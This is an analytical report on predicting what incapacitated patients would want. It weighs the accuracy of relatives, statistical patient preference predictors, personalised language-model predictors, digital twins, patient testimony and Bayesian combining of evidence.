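Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude rule of this kind. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest. The rule gives the same answer for every patient in a scenario, so someone who knew what most patients wanted in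 each scenario could do at least as well by always guessing that.

Meier and colleagues' study of Swiss couples suggests when a partner's opinion adds information. They asked about three medical decisions and let partners answer that they had no idea.

| Decision | Most common answer | Share giving it | Partners who predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-prolonging measures after losing capacity, with recovery unlikely | Refuse | 94.6% | 8.4% |
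| Resuscitation if the heart or breathing stopped, in current health | Accept | 63.3% | 27.3% |
| Reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms | Accept | 59.1% | 30.4% |

On the first question, 81.3% of partners were right. Leaving out those who had no idea raises this to 91%, still below the 95% that a base-rate guess would score. On the other two questions, where opinion was more divided, a rough calculation from the average scores suggests that partners who gave an answer were right about 65% of the time, compared with 61% for the base-rate guess. So asking partners seems to work slightly better than the base-rate guess when people disagree, but may do worse when nearly everyone agrees.

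Two methods with the same overall accuracy can also be wrong about different people. Suppose that 78 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 22 would want it. Guessing from the base rate that every patient would refuse is right about all 78 and wrong about all 22. Relatives might be right about 66 of the first group and 12 of the second, which is also 78 in total. If the man from the crash is one of the 22, his wife has a better than even chance of getting his wishes right, while the base-rate guess is certain to get them wrong.

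### When relatives report their own wishes

Relatives often assume a patient would want what they would want themselves, a mistake psychologists call projection. In 2001 Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patients'. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to affect whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment for a patient with dementia.

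Projection can produce respectable accuracy without any knowledge of the patient. Suppose that 80% of people would refuse a treatment, and that a husband and wife are no more alike than two strangers. If each simply reports their own wish as the other's, they will be right whenever they happen to agree:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

This is exactly the review's average accuracy of 68%, so that figure is not, by itself, evidence that the relatives knew the patients' wishes. It also doesn't show that all of them were projecting, since the scenarios varied and many relatives must have known something.

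Researchers can separate knowledge from projection by looking at patients and relatives who want different things. In these pairs, a relative who knows the patient will often be right about what they want, while one who projects will always be wrong. An interviewer can use the same idea at the hospital by asking the man's wife what she would want for herself before asking what he would want. If the answers match, the interviewer can ask what he said or did that makes her think so. She may have a good reason, because couples often share values.

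Some relatives say what they think is best for the patient instead of predicting what the patient would choose. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, one study found that 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. These surrogates were using something like the best-interests standard, so counting their answers as failed predictions would be misleading. The same paper cites a review in which accuracy improved when researchers explicitly told relatives to use substituted judgment. A system that collects relatives' opinions should therefore ask "What would he choose?" and "What do you think is best for him?" as separate questions.

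Relatives also seem to find some outcomes harder to judge than others. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) compared the points at which surrogates and the people they were deciding for would switch from one option to the other. The surrogates were less accurate when the possible outcome was living with physical or cognitive impairment than when it was death. The statistical tests had only 22 participants, so the result needs repeating, but it is relevant to the man's wife, who has to think about impaired survival.

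### A predictor built from other people's answers

Projection uses one person's wishes to predict another's, while a statistical model can use the wishes of thousands of people. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate an incapacitated patient's choice from the choices of similar people. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes how researchers would survey a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experience of illness, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. A model would learn which characteristics go with which choices and apply the pattern to the patient.

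A simple version adds up a score s and converts it into a probability:

P(wants treatment) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that s starts at 0.55, or a 63% chance of wanting resuscitation. The model subtracts 0.9 for being over 80 and 0.4 for poor health, and adds 0.3 for regular churchgoing. For a churchgoing woman of 84 in poor health, s is −0.45 and the probability is 39%. The model would predict that she refuses, but about four in ten women like her would accept, so her daughter should see the 39% as well as the prediction.

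Rid and Wendler suggested that the prediction could help doctors and relatives discuss the decision, serve as a default that a relative may reject, or serve as a stronger default that only a compelling reason would override. None of these uses suits a newborn, who has never had a wish about treatment for the model to estimate.

### The Swiss resuscitation models

Most of the debate about such predictors took place before anyone had built one with machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. They predicted only whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped.

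The researchers built three models. The first used only demographic facts, the second used information that a hospital record would probably contain, and the third added more detailed information about the person's preferences. To avoid testing a model on people it had learned from, they divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every group. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

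The abstract doesn't say what share of people wanted resuscitation, but 63.3% did among the couples studied by Meier and colleagues, who took part in the same Swiss survey. If Starke's larger sample was similar, answering "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time. The best model, at 70.6% accuracy, would then get about 73 more people right in every thousand and still be wrong about 294. That is an improvement, but much smaller than the model's gain of 206 per thousand over a coin toss.

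The partners in the couples study may have been easy to beat. They averaged only about 54% on the two questions that divided opinion, if "no idea" counts as a wrong answer. Answering "yes" for everyone would probably also have beaten them on resuscitation. But it helps when a daughter admits that she doesn't know her mother's wishes, because doctors can then look for other evidence.

The resuscitation question in the Swiss survey also concerned people's current health, so the models are of little use for predicting what the man from the crash would want. Nearly two-thirds of the couples wanted resuscitation in their current health, but almost everyone refused life-prolonging measures after a loss of capacity with little hope of recovery. These answers seem consistent because they concern different conditions, though Meier and colleagues regard them as inconsistent. However accurate it was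 in the survey, a model trained on the resuscitation question could predict "yes" for a man who would have said "no" in his present condition. Before relying on a predictor, a hospital would need survey answers about each condition in which it planned to use it.

### Whether group statistics disrespect the patient

Many critics would object even if the models were more accurate. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that medical decisions should reflect the patient's own values rather than broad correlations with race, age or income. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, reviewed 16 publications and found related objections, including that predictions from demographic facts ignore people's ability to form, revise and justify their preferences by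 reasoning. The 72-year-old woman with dementia had reasons for asking her daughter to refuse treatment, and a model could correctly predict her choice from her age and sex without including any of those reasons.

One reply is that relatives generalise too. A son who says "nobody of her generation wants to die on a machine" is generalising about a group without data. A relative who projects their own wishes onto the patient is generalising from one person. So if statistical reasoning disrespects the patient, relying on a relative instead of a model won't always avoid the disrespect, and it may make the prediction less accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues add that a predictor need not assume that everyone in a group wants the same thing, since it estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with a choice.

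The reply is weaker when a relative knows something specific about the patient. If the man told his wife after visiting his uncle that he would accept any disability as long as he could recognise his children, she can apply his own value to his case. She can also notice when a generalisation doesn't fit him, for example because he stopped believing in the religion on his hospital form. A model can correct for that only if somebody has recorded it. Having evidence from the patient's own life therefore matters more than whether a person or a computer makes the prediction. Some researchers now propose training language models on such evidence, which would answer part of the objection.

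*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and attributes this partly to historical mistrust and partly to cultural differences. A model trained on those orders could treat mistrust of hospitals as a wish for resuscitation. It might correctly predict what a Black patient would have chosen, but partly because people like him expected doctors to treat them badly. Designers could compare the model's accuracy with and without race as an input, but postcode or insurance might carry much of the same information.

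The patient's consent would answer some of these worries. Refolo and colleagues describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want doctors to use a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. If the man had wanted this, using a predictor would follow his wishes about how to decide, even if it had little information about which treatment he wanted. But most patients will never have been asked, and inferring their answer from the survey would again mean relying on a base rate.

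Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that doctors should compare the available methods with one another, since nobody can know for certain what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. That seems right when the patient left no instructions. Funer and Hempeler argue for following any instructions the patient did leave rather than a prediction, because a stated wish is more direct evidence than a statistical inference, and because a prediction lacks the authority of an actual decision, as Dworkin also argued.

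### People who live with the condition

Most people in these surveys were imagining a life they had never lived. People who have lived it and can describe it are often more positive about it than healthy people expect. In 1999 the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger called this the "disability paradox", after interviewing 153 people with disabilities. About 54% of those with moderate or serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent.

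People with locked-in syndrome are a striking example, because many healthy people imagine the condition as being buried alive. In 2011 Marie-Aurélie Bruno and her colleagues published a survey of members of a French association for people with the syndrome. Respondents rated their present well-being from −5 (as bad as the worst period of their life before the syndrome) to +5 (as good as the best). Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 (72%) reported being happy and 18 (28%) reported being unhappy. Those who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier.

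Even so, 58% of the respondents did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, although only 7% wanted euthanasia. Some of those who did not want resuscitation must have been happy. So a doctor who learns that most locked-in people are content still doesn't know what treatment they would choose, and a predictor trained on well-being could get those choices badly wrong.

The survey also missed many people. Bruno's team invited 168 members but had no usable rating from 103 of them. The share of members who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all 103 were unhappy, to 89%, if all 103 were happy. Neither extreme is likely, but the result could depend a lot on who answered. Everyone who did answer could communicate in some way, usually with a helper. The man from the crash, if he is conscious, cannot communicate at all, which may be much worse.

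For the newborn, the most similar people who can say how their lives have gone are adults who were born very early. The paediatrician Saroj Saigal and her colleagues followed Canadians born between 1977 and 1982 who had weighed a kilogram or less at birth. When the participants were in their early twenties, the team asked them to value their own health using a "standard gamble". In this exercise, a person imagines a treatment that will either give them perfect health or kill them, and names the highest risk of death they would accept. Someone who would accept a 10% risk gives their present health a value of 0.9. On average, the adults born early valued their health about as highly as others of their age, although many more of them had impairments.

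Doctors and nurses tend to be more pessimistic than parents about life with a disability. In 1999 Saigal's team asked health professionals, parents and teenagers to rate imaginary children with various disabilities. Of the professionals, 64% rated at least one of the children's conditions as worse than death, compared with 45% of the parents. Such professionals advise parents like the newborn's, so her parents would do well to hear from families too.

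### Why healthy people expect worse

One explanation is that people adapt but don't expect to. People who imagine losing the use of their legs think about stairs and wheelchairs and forget that most of the day would still be meals, conversation and television. Jason Riis and colleagues tested this in 2005 with 49 dialysis patients and 49 similar healthy people, who recorded their mood at random moments for a week. The patients' average mood was almost as good as the healthy group's, but healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much more miserable. Because participants rated their mood in the moment, the result does not depend on how well they remembered the week.

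Adaptation to a loss cannot explain how adults born early see their lives, because most of their impairments date from birth or soon after. They may have built good lives from the start. Adaptation also has limits among people who become disabled later. In 2007, Richard Lucas used German and British surveys that had followed the same people for years, and found that people's satisfaction with life fell when they became disabled and mostly stayed lower. So healthy people may exaggerate the harm of disability but still be right that there is some.

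A second explanation is that the person's standards have changed. A man who once called a day good if he had ridden his motorcycle may now call it good if nothing hurt. If he feels worse than before but gives the same number, his rating is misleading. Bruno's scale was meant to prevent this by tying the numbers to real periods in the person's past, though that relies on memory. But the man may instead have come to care more about his children and less about motorcycles. In that case his rating accurately reflects how his life is going by his present values. Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about whether a person's present or earlier values should count.

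Researchers also have to decide whose standards to use. When Saigal's team followed their group into their thirties, they used a questionnaire that scores each limitation by how much the general public would dislike it. By this measure, the adults born early scored lower than their peers. A system trained on those scores would mostly learn what healthy people think of disability, even though the people answering the questionnaires might have disabilities themselves.

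The third explanation is selective survival and selective response. Suppose 100 people become locked in, and 60 would eventually be content and 40 miserable. If 80% of the contented and 40% of the miserable live long enough to join an association and answer its survey, the researchers hear from 48 contented people and 16 miserable ones. They report that 75% are content when the true figure is 60%. About half of the babies as small as those in Saigal's study died, and the survivors with the most severe impairments could not do the standard gamble.

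All three explanations can be true, but they affect the decision differently. If healthy people fail to foresee adaptation, doctors should tell the man's wife what people in his condition report. If the happiest people are the most likely to answer, she should discount those reports somewhat. Researchers could help separate these two explanations by following a group from the day of injury and recording who dies or stops answering.

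### People who recovered

People who recover from an unresponsive state can describe what it was like, which relatives and staff cannot. Kate Bainbridge, a British teacher, became unresponsive after a viral infection in 1997. She later recovered enough to communicate, and described being frightened when staff cleared her lungs without explanation, and at times wanting to die. Her account is a good reason for nurses to explain each procedure, even if a patient never responds. It is much weaker evidence of how common such experiences are, because people who recover usually had milder injuries.

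Most people who recover from a severe brain injury remember little or nothing of the early weeks, but they may still have felt things at the time. In a 2017 study of 260 patients under general anaesthetic, Robert Sanders and colleagues used a tight cuff to keep the muscle blocker out of one forearm, then asked the patients to squeeze a hand just after a breathing tube had gone in. Twelve patients squeezed, and five of them signalled that they were in pain. None of the patients questioned after surgery remembered anything. Anaesthesia is not a coma, but the experiment shows that a person can respond to a question, report pain and later remember neither.

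Memories can also change once a condition is over. In 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, with people whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients said they would give up more of their remaining life to avoid having a colostomy than the current patients said they would. Either group might be right about what a colostomy is like, so recovered patients' accounts are valuable but shouldn't automatically override those of people who still have the condition.

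An AI system could make this testimony easier to use, although applying it to a patient who cannot communicate would be an extrapolation. A designer could train one predictor on people who imagine a condition and another on people who live with it, and show the family both results. If 70% of healthy men would refuse treatment in the husband's position, but only 30% of men who have been in that position would, an average would hide the difference between the groups, which is what his wife most needs to know. With both figures, she could ask herself which group he would have trusted.

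Nobody can offer the 84-year-old woman's daughter this kind of testimony. People with mild dementia can describe their lives, but they can only imagine the later stages, and people do not recover from advanced Alzheimer's disease to report what it was like. For that stage, the daughter has only her mother's old request and current behavior.

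## Using what the person said and did before

One remembered request is weak evidence, but most adults leave much more than that. The woman with dementia may have signed a form, told her doctor what frightened her, turned down an operation and written thousands of emails. The man from the crash probably never signed anything about treatment, though his phone may hold fifteen years of messages. Somebody has to find these records, decide which are relevant to the present choice, and judge whether the person still held the same view when they lost capacity. Language models can now search such records in minutes, or imitate the person who wrote them.

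### From a signed directive to old messages

An advance directive sets out what treatment a person would want if they could no longer decide, so it requires less guesswork than other records. If the woman wrote that she refuses antibiotics for pneumonia if she has advanced dementia, her daughter has little to interpret. If she refused only "heroic measures", her daughter has to guess whether that includes antibiotics.

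| Record, most direct first | What the family still has to work out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Directive written for this situation | Whether she later changed her mind | She may have signed a standard form without picturing the condition |
| Recorded conversation about care | Whether her remarks cover this treatment | She may have been upset, joking or sparing somebody's feelings |
| Life-history questionnaire | How her values apply to a medical choice | It lists what she valued but not what she would give up for it |
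| Past medical choices | Whether her reasons then apply now | Cost, fear or a persuasive doctor may have decided the matter |
| Messages and online posts | Nearly everything about treatment | People write for an audience |

A life-history questionnaire covers work, family, faith and daily routines. Many British hospitals use one called *This is me*, a leaflet from the Alzheimer's Society that a relative can help to fill in. These questionnaires are good for learning that a patient hates closed doors. They are less useful for deciding about antibiotics, because a patient's answers can show that she values both her independence and her time with her family without showing which she would give up for the other.

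Past medical choices are more convincing evidence of a person's preferences than a form because they had real consequences for the person, but the reasons behind them matter. Earp and colleagues describe a patient who refused intravenous drugs because of a morbid fear of needles. They would not withhold the drugs after the patient lost capacity, because the refusal came from fear rather than the patient's values. They also accept that people may curate how they appear in social media posts, but point out that people may polish their answers in advance care planning too.

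*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much more can be learned from a person's earlier answer to the same question than from their answers to other questions, although its questions were not medical. It uses a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. It isolates the lasting part of each person's particular view on a question, after allowing for the average answer and the person's general tendency to answer high or low. The person's earlier answer to the same question accounted for 58% of that lasting part, while a language model given their answers to other questions accounted for about 10%.

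Even a direct record of a person's wishes doesn't help if nobody reads it. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) notes that clinicians often cannot open forms completed elsewhere, and that many people do not know they can update theirs. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

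Relatives may also learn little from reading a directive. In 2001 Peter Ditto and colleagues published a trial with 401 older patients and the surrogates they had chosen. Some surrogates read a directive about specific illnesses, others read a statement of what the patient valued, and some also discussed the document with the patient. None of this made their predictions of the patient's wishes significantly more accurate. A relative should therefore check line by line what the document covers before deciding that it confirms what they already believed.

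### How long a wish lasts

Prince and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 70% of preferences about end-of-life care stay the same over time. A 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were more stable among seriously ill patients than among healthier older people, and that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. The woman's request was a refusal, which is mildly reassuring, but she made it when she was well.

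Some of the other 30% may not be real changes of mind. In the survey that Ahn and colleagues used, 39% of the variation in how people differed from the average was noise that did not repeat four weeks later. Medical wishes may be steadier than survey answers, but a person who ticks a different box a year later may have been unsure both times.

An old record needs discounting, though perhaps by less than its age suggests. Suppose that a person has a probability h of switching between accepting and refusing a treatment each year. The chance that they hold the original view after t years is

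½ · (1 + (1 − 2h)^t)

The woman spoke to her daughter twelve years ago. With h at 2%, the chance that she would still agree is about 81%, and with h at 5% it is about 64%. But if she lost capacity seven years after the conversation, she had only seven years in which to reconsider. Under substituted judgment only those years count, so the chances rise to 88% and 74%.

People often don't notice that they have changed their minds. In 2008 Stefanie Sharman and colleagues reported that most older adults whose treatment wishes had changed over a year wrongly remembered having held the new wishes all along. Someone who misremembers in this way has no reason to correct an old form. Doctors could help by asking the questions again every few years without first showing patients their previous answers.

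Sim and colleagues saw preferences change within a single workshop. They asked 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train an experimental program called ACPAgent to make resuscitation decisions for them. Participants chose the activities and goals of care that mattered to them and rated how they would balance a longer life against pain and cost. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life.

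Nine of the 15 revised at least one preference along the way. The activities they valued hardly changed, but their goals of care and their views on pain and cost changed more. One woman cut both of her ratings from 5 to 1 after reading about a long period of dependency that ended in a nursing home. Some participants made changes partly to steer the program, so the count doesn't reliably show how many changed their minds. Still, it suggests that a form completed without concrete cases may record a person's first thoughts about questions they have never had to face.

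### How a personalised predictor would work

A personalised predictor estimates a patient's choice from that patient's own words and records, usually with a language model. Earp and colleagues proposed the best-known design in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They had not finished a detailed prototype by April 2026, so the example below uses the man from the crash to show how the design is meant to work.

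Consent comes first, and ideally the patient would have given it while he was well, choosing which sources the system could use, such as his medical records but not his messages to his brother. If he never did, his wife might consent for him, or the designers could use only what he had posted publicly. The hospital could run an openly available model on its own computers so that his data never left the building.

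The next step is to collect data, and Earp and colleagues list health records, emails, questionnaires, structured interviews and social media among the possible sources. For people who plan ahead, they imagine a long interview with an AI system about medical values, which would produce much more relevant text than a lifetime of everyday emails.

Engineers then fine-tune the language model, which means they continue its training on the man's own writing. The model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, and fine-tuning shifts these probabilities towards the sort of thing he would write. Engineers choose how much of the model to adjust and how many times to go through his data. If they adjust too little, the model may answer with whatever view was most common in its original training. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that only testing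 can settle.

A doctor then puts the question to the model, describing the man's condition, his prospects and the treatment. Small differences in wording, including politeness, can change a model's answer, so the team could ask in twenty different ways. If the model predicted refusal in eleven versions and acceptance in nine, its prediction would not be useful. Agreement across all twenty would show that its answer was stable, though a stable answer can still be wrong. Earp and colleagues also want the doctor to ask which treatment fits the patient's deeper values, because predicting his literal choice might reproduce a phobia or a passing mood.

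Finally, the prediction goes to his wife and doctors, who may choose not to see it and remain responsible for the decision. Earp and colleagues suggest that the system could give reasons. In their example, it cites a dated email in which a man writes about a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke, and says he would never want to be kept alive like that. A wife could check that such an email was real, but not whether it had affected the prediction, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its answer.

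### Tests with treatment choices

Researchers have tested several parts of this plan. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between two imaginary treatments. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. They generated 50 synthetic patients, each with 48 choices, from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. They then showed 28 of a patient's choices to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the other 20.

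GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time when every patient's examples were the same questions, and 69.9% when the examples were chosen at random. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten and then levelled off. Cheng and her colleagues describe the 70% as comparable to the accuracy of human surrogates. But the surrogates faced different questions, so the similar figures are weak evidence that GPT-4 does as well as they do. It would be better to compare GPT-4 with a rule such as always choosing the treatment with the longer survival.

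*CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, used 605 synthetic patients who each made six choices between kidneys for transplant. GPT-4 predicted a held-out choice correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. A single choice reveals very little about a person, so most of the 75.5% probably came from what nearly everyone wants in a kidney. The gain of 4.5 percentage points better indicates how much GPT-4 learned about individuals.

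Synthetic patients are also unusually easy to model, because a statistical formula generated their choices from three features of each kidney and some random error. Real patients might refuse a kidney for reasons the formula leaves out, such as their religion or what happened to a relative.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied choices about which patient should receive a kidney, with less encouraging results. Giving language models 20 of a respondent's own decisions as examples led to little or no improvement in predicting the rest. A small neural network fitted separately to each respondent's 20 examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% in a version that allowed for indecision, so the examples contained useful information about the individual that the language models did not use.

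A fair comparison between a model and human surrogates needs a large enough sample of real patients. If a model averaged 80% accuracy across 12 patients, with a standard deviation of 15 points between patients, the 95% confidence interval for that average would run from about 70% to 90%. The model might then be much more accurate than relatives, who average 68%, or only slightly more accurate.

In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues gave language models clinical notes and a profile of each patient's values for 50 simulated patients. According to Earp and colleagues, the models produced medically reasonable recommendations. This is evidence that a model can apply values that somebody has already written down, but the man's wife first has to find out what his values were.

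ACPAgent matched the first choices of participants in Sim and colleagues' workshops in 56 of 75 cases, or 75%. Predicting the most common answer in each scenario would have matched 53, although those predictions have a slight advantage because they are based on the same 15 people's answers. Participants said they agreed with ACPAgent's recommendation in 65 cases, or 86.7%, which makes it look like the best method of all, but in nine of those cases the participant had first chosen the opposite and then changed their mind.

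NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project in Singapore, cites the 86.7% as a result from an early prototype. But in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Kenny Choo, who worked on ACPAgent, cautions against treating it as a measure of success, because people may agree with the program either because it understood them or because they tend to defer to machines. He also worries that someone who adopts the program's phrasing may adopt its position too. If so, the wish it later reports to a hospital would come partly from the program itself.

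### Does knowing more about a person help?

A predictor is personal only if its answer depends on who the person is. Researchers have tested this on a large scale with "digital twins", language models that receive detailed information about a real person and then answer questions as that person would. The questions are mostly about opinions and consumer choices, so applying the results to medical wishes is an extrapolation.

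*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did.

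| What the model knew | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The person's full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full set of answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic facts, which was not significant. It raised the correlation to 0.20, which is still weak. Twins can score well on accuracy while hardly distinguishing one person from another, because most people's answers are fairly close to the average.

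Ahn and colleagues explain this by dividing an answer into four parts:

answer = average answer + general tendency + particular view + noise

Suppose the question is whether the man would accept a feeding tube. He might have a general tendency to want treatment more than most people do, and a particular view that he would accept a wheelchair but not a tube. General tendencies accounted for 6% of the variation in how people differed from the average, particular views accounted for 55%, and the rest was noise. So knowing someone's general tendency is much less informative than knowing what they think about the specific question.

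In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everybody was 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100 more accurate than using the language model. The newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro distinguished people less well than GPT-4.1 did. Fine-tuning reduced how much of people's particular views the models recovered in both comparisons. The fine-tuned models learned from many people's survey answers, whereas Earp and colleagues would train on one patient's writing, so this result is a reason for caution about their design but does not test it.

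Earp and colleagues draw hope from a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built AI agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people. The agents matched people's answers on a large social survey about 69% of the time. People matched their own answers about 81% of the time when asked again two weeks later, so the agents reached 85% of people's own consistency. Ahn and colleagues did not analyse Park's agents, but in another set of twins scored the same way, the language model reached 89.0% and the average answer reached 92.6%.

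Richer data can help when it is relevant to the question. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that digital twins predicted personality better when given a person's answers to related questions, and that a small set of relevant answers worked almost as well as the full data. Ahn and colleagues found that their main model recovered far more of people's particular views about policies than about other matters. For a medical predictor, these findings favour asking a person twenty questions about treatment over collecting another ten thousand messages.

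In a classic test, about 45% of people refuse a vaccine, apparently because they see harm caused by acting as worse than harm caused by doing nothing. Zhang and Ma's twins refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, depending on the model. If medical predictors have the same bias, they will most often misrepresent patients who would refuse a treatment that seems sensible. Telling the models the date or describing current events made little difference to their accuracy, which is a bad sign for a predictor that has to infer what a woman wanted at 72 from emails she began writing at 50.

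### Predicting or retrieving

Marchegiani argues that a personalised predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the man's messages show clearly what he wanted, his wife can read them herself. If they do not, the model's predictions will be based on patterns it learned from other people. Those predictions may also mislead her, because she would naturally assume that the output of a model trained on her husband's messages reflected something he believed.

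Her main example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. In one version of the case, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said so herself. Recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt this view, but she kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgment. A model fine-tuned on all her messages would probably reproduce the view that appears most often. It would also discard the date and audience of each remark, which a reader would need in order to see that she was changing her mind.

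Marchegiani proposes a "patient preference retriever" instead. It would use vector search, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. A doctor would type a question, and the software would find the passages in the patient's records that are closest to it in meaning. It would quote them word for word, sort them into those for and against treatment, and add the date, the context and a link to the original. The family and doctors would then decide what the passages meant.

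She concedes that this has drawbacks. Exact quotations could expose an affair or a friend's secrets, so she suggests that someone bound by confidentiality might read the results first. The search may also miss something relevant. And a family that hoped for an answer may get a list of conflicting remarks, though she thinks this is better than a prediction that hides the conflict.

Defenders of predictors can reply that much of the evidence falls between her two cases. Suppose that the man never mentioned life support but made six remarks about dependence, each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse it as from someone who would accept it. If the remarks are independent, together they raise the chance that he would refuse from 50% to about 92%. His wife could read all six without realising how strongly they suggest refusal when combined. But a good predictor would have to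 account for whether the remarks are independent. If he made all six in the week after his uncle's funeral, they may be worth little more than one remark, which would raise the chance only to 60%.

Retrieval also involves some of the guesswork that Marchegiani dislikes. In her own example, the software lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might refuse life-sustaining treatment, and her remark that faith is a big part of who she is as a sign that she might want it. Neither is a statement about treatment, so both inferences depend on a generalisation about what donors or religious people tend to want.

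The digital-twin research gives this reply some support. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the personal records behind the twins and other people's answers to each question. In one dataset, it explained 15% of the variation in how people differed from the average, compared with 5% for the language model. The records therefore contained indirect evidence that a predictor could use. But the statistical model needed other people's answers to the same question, which the patient's emails cannot supply.

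Retrieval seems the safer place to start for now, because relatives can check a quotation and current language models recover little about a person's preferences from indirect evidence. A hospital that also wanted a prediction could run the model twice, with and without the man's records. If the answer stayed the same, the hospital should tell his wife that his records had not changed it and that it might be little more than a guess about people in general. If the answer changed, the hospital could remove the records one at a time to find out which ones affected it, and show her those.

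### People who never had language

This source of evidence is missing for people who never had language. The newborn has said nothing, and any messages her parents wrote before her birth are evidence only of their hopes. Earp and colleagues propose their predictor only for people who could once decide for themselves.

The man of forty with a profound intellectual disability may have a thicker file than anybody else in this report, but other people wrote all of it. The notes can show what he reached for and what he pushed away, which is good evidence of what he likes and wants. If engineers fine-tuned a language model on forty years of these notes, it would learn to write like his carers. If someone then asked the model whether he wanted a hip operation, it could easily write a fluent answer beginning with "I" in words that were not his.

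## Combining the sources and testing the result

Doctors who want to know what a patient would have chosen may have a survey of similar people, accounts from two relatives and fifteen years of the patient's messages. These sources often suggest different choices, and someone has to combine them into one estimate without counting the same evidence twice. Researchers then have to find out how often such estimates are right without being able to ask the patients.

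### Updating the odds

In a hypothetical case, a 78-year-old man is unconscious with a severe infection. His heart may stop, and his doctors need to know whether he would want them to try to restart it. Every number in this example is invented except his daughter's accuracy of 68%, the average for surrogates in the review by Shalowitz and colleagues.

Among people like him, 60% want resuscitation, so the odds that he wants it are 60 to 40, or 1.5. His daughter says he would not. If she is right 68% of the time whatever he wants, she would say this 32% of the time if he wanted resuscitation and 68% of the time if he did not. By Bayes' rule, the doctors multiply the odds by the ratio of those two figures:

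1.5 × 0.32 / 0.68 ≈ 0.71

Odds of 0.71 correspond to a probability of 0.71 / 1.71, or about 41%.

His son agrees with her, but he is remembering the same conversation as his sister, a Christmas dinner at which their father said he never wanted "all those machines". The son's report makes it more certain that their father said this, but it adds almost nothing about whether he was thinking of resuscitation, so the estimate should stay close to 41%. If the doctors multiplied by the same ratio again, they would count the same evidence twice, and the odds would fall to 0.33 and the probability to just under 25%.

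Whether the difference matters depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that withholding resuscitation he wanted would be k times as bad as giving him resuscitation he did not want. If p is the probability that he wants it, the expected harm is k · p from withholding and 1 − p from resuscitating. Resuscitation is then the better choice when

p > 1 / (1 + k)

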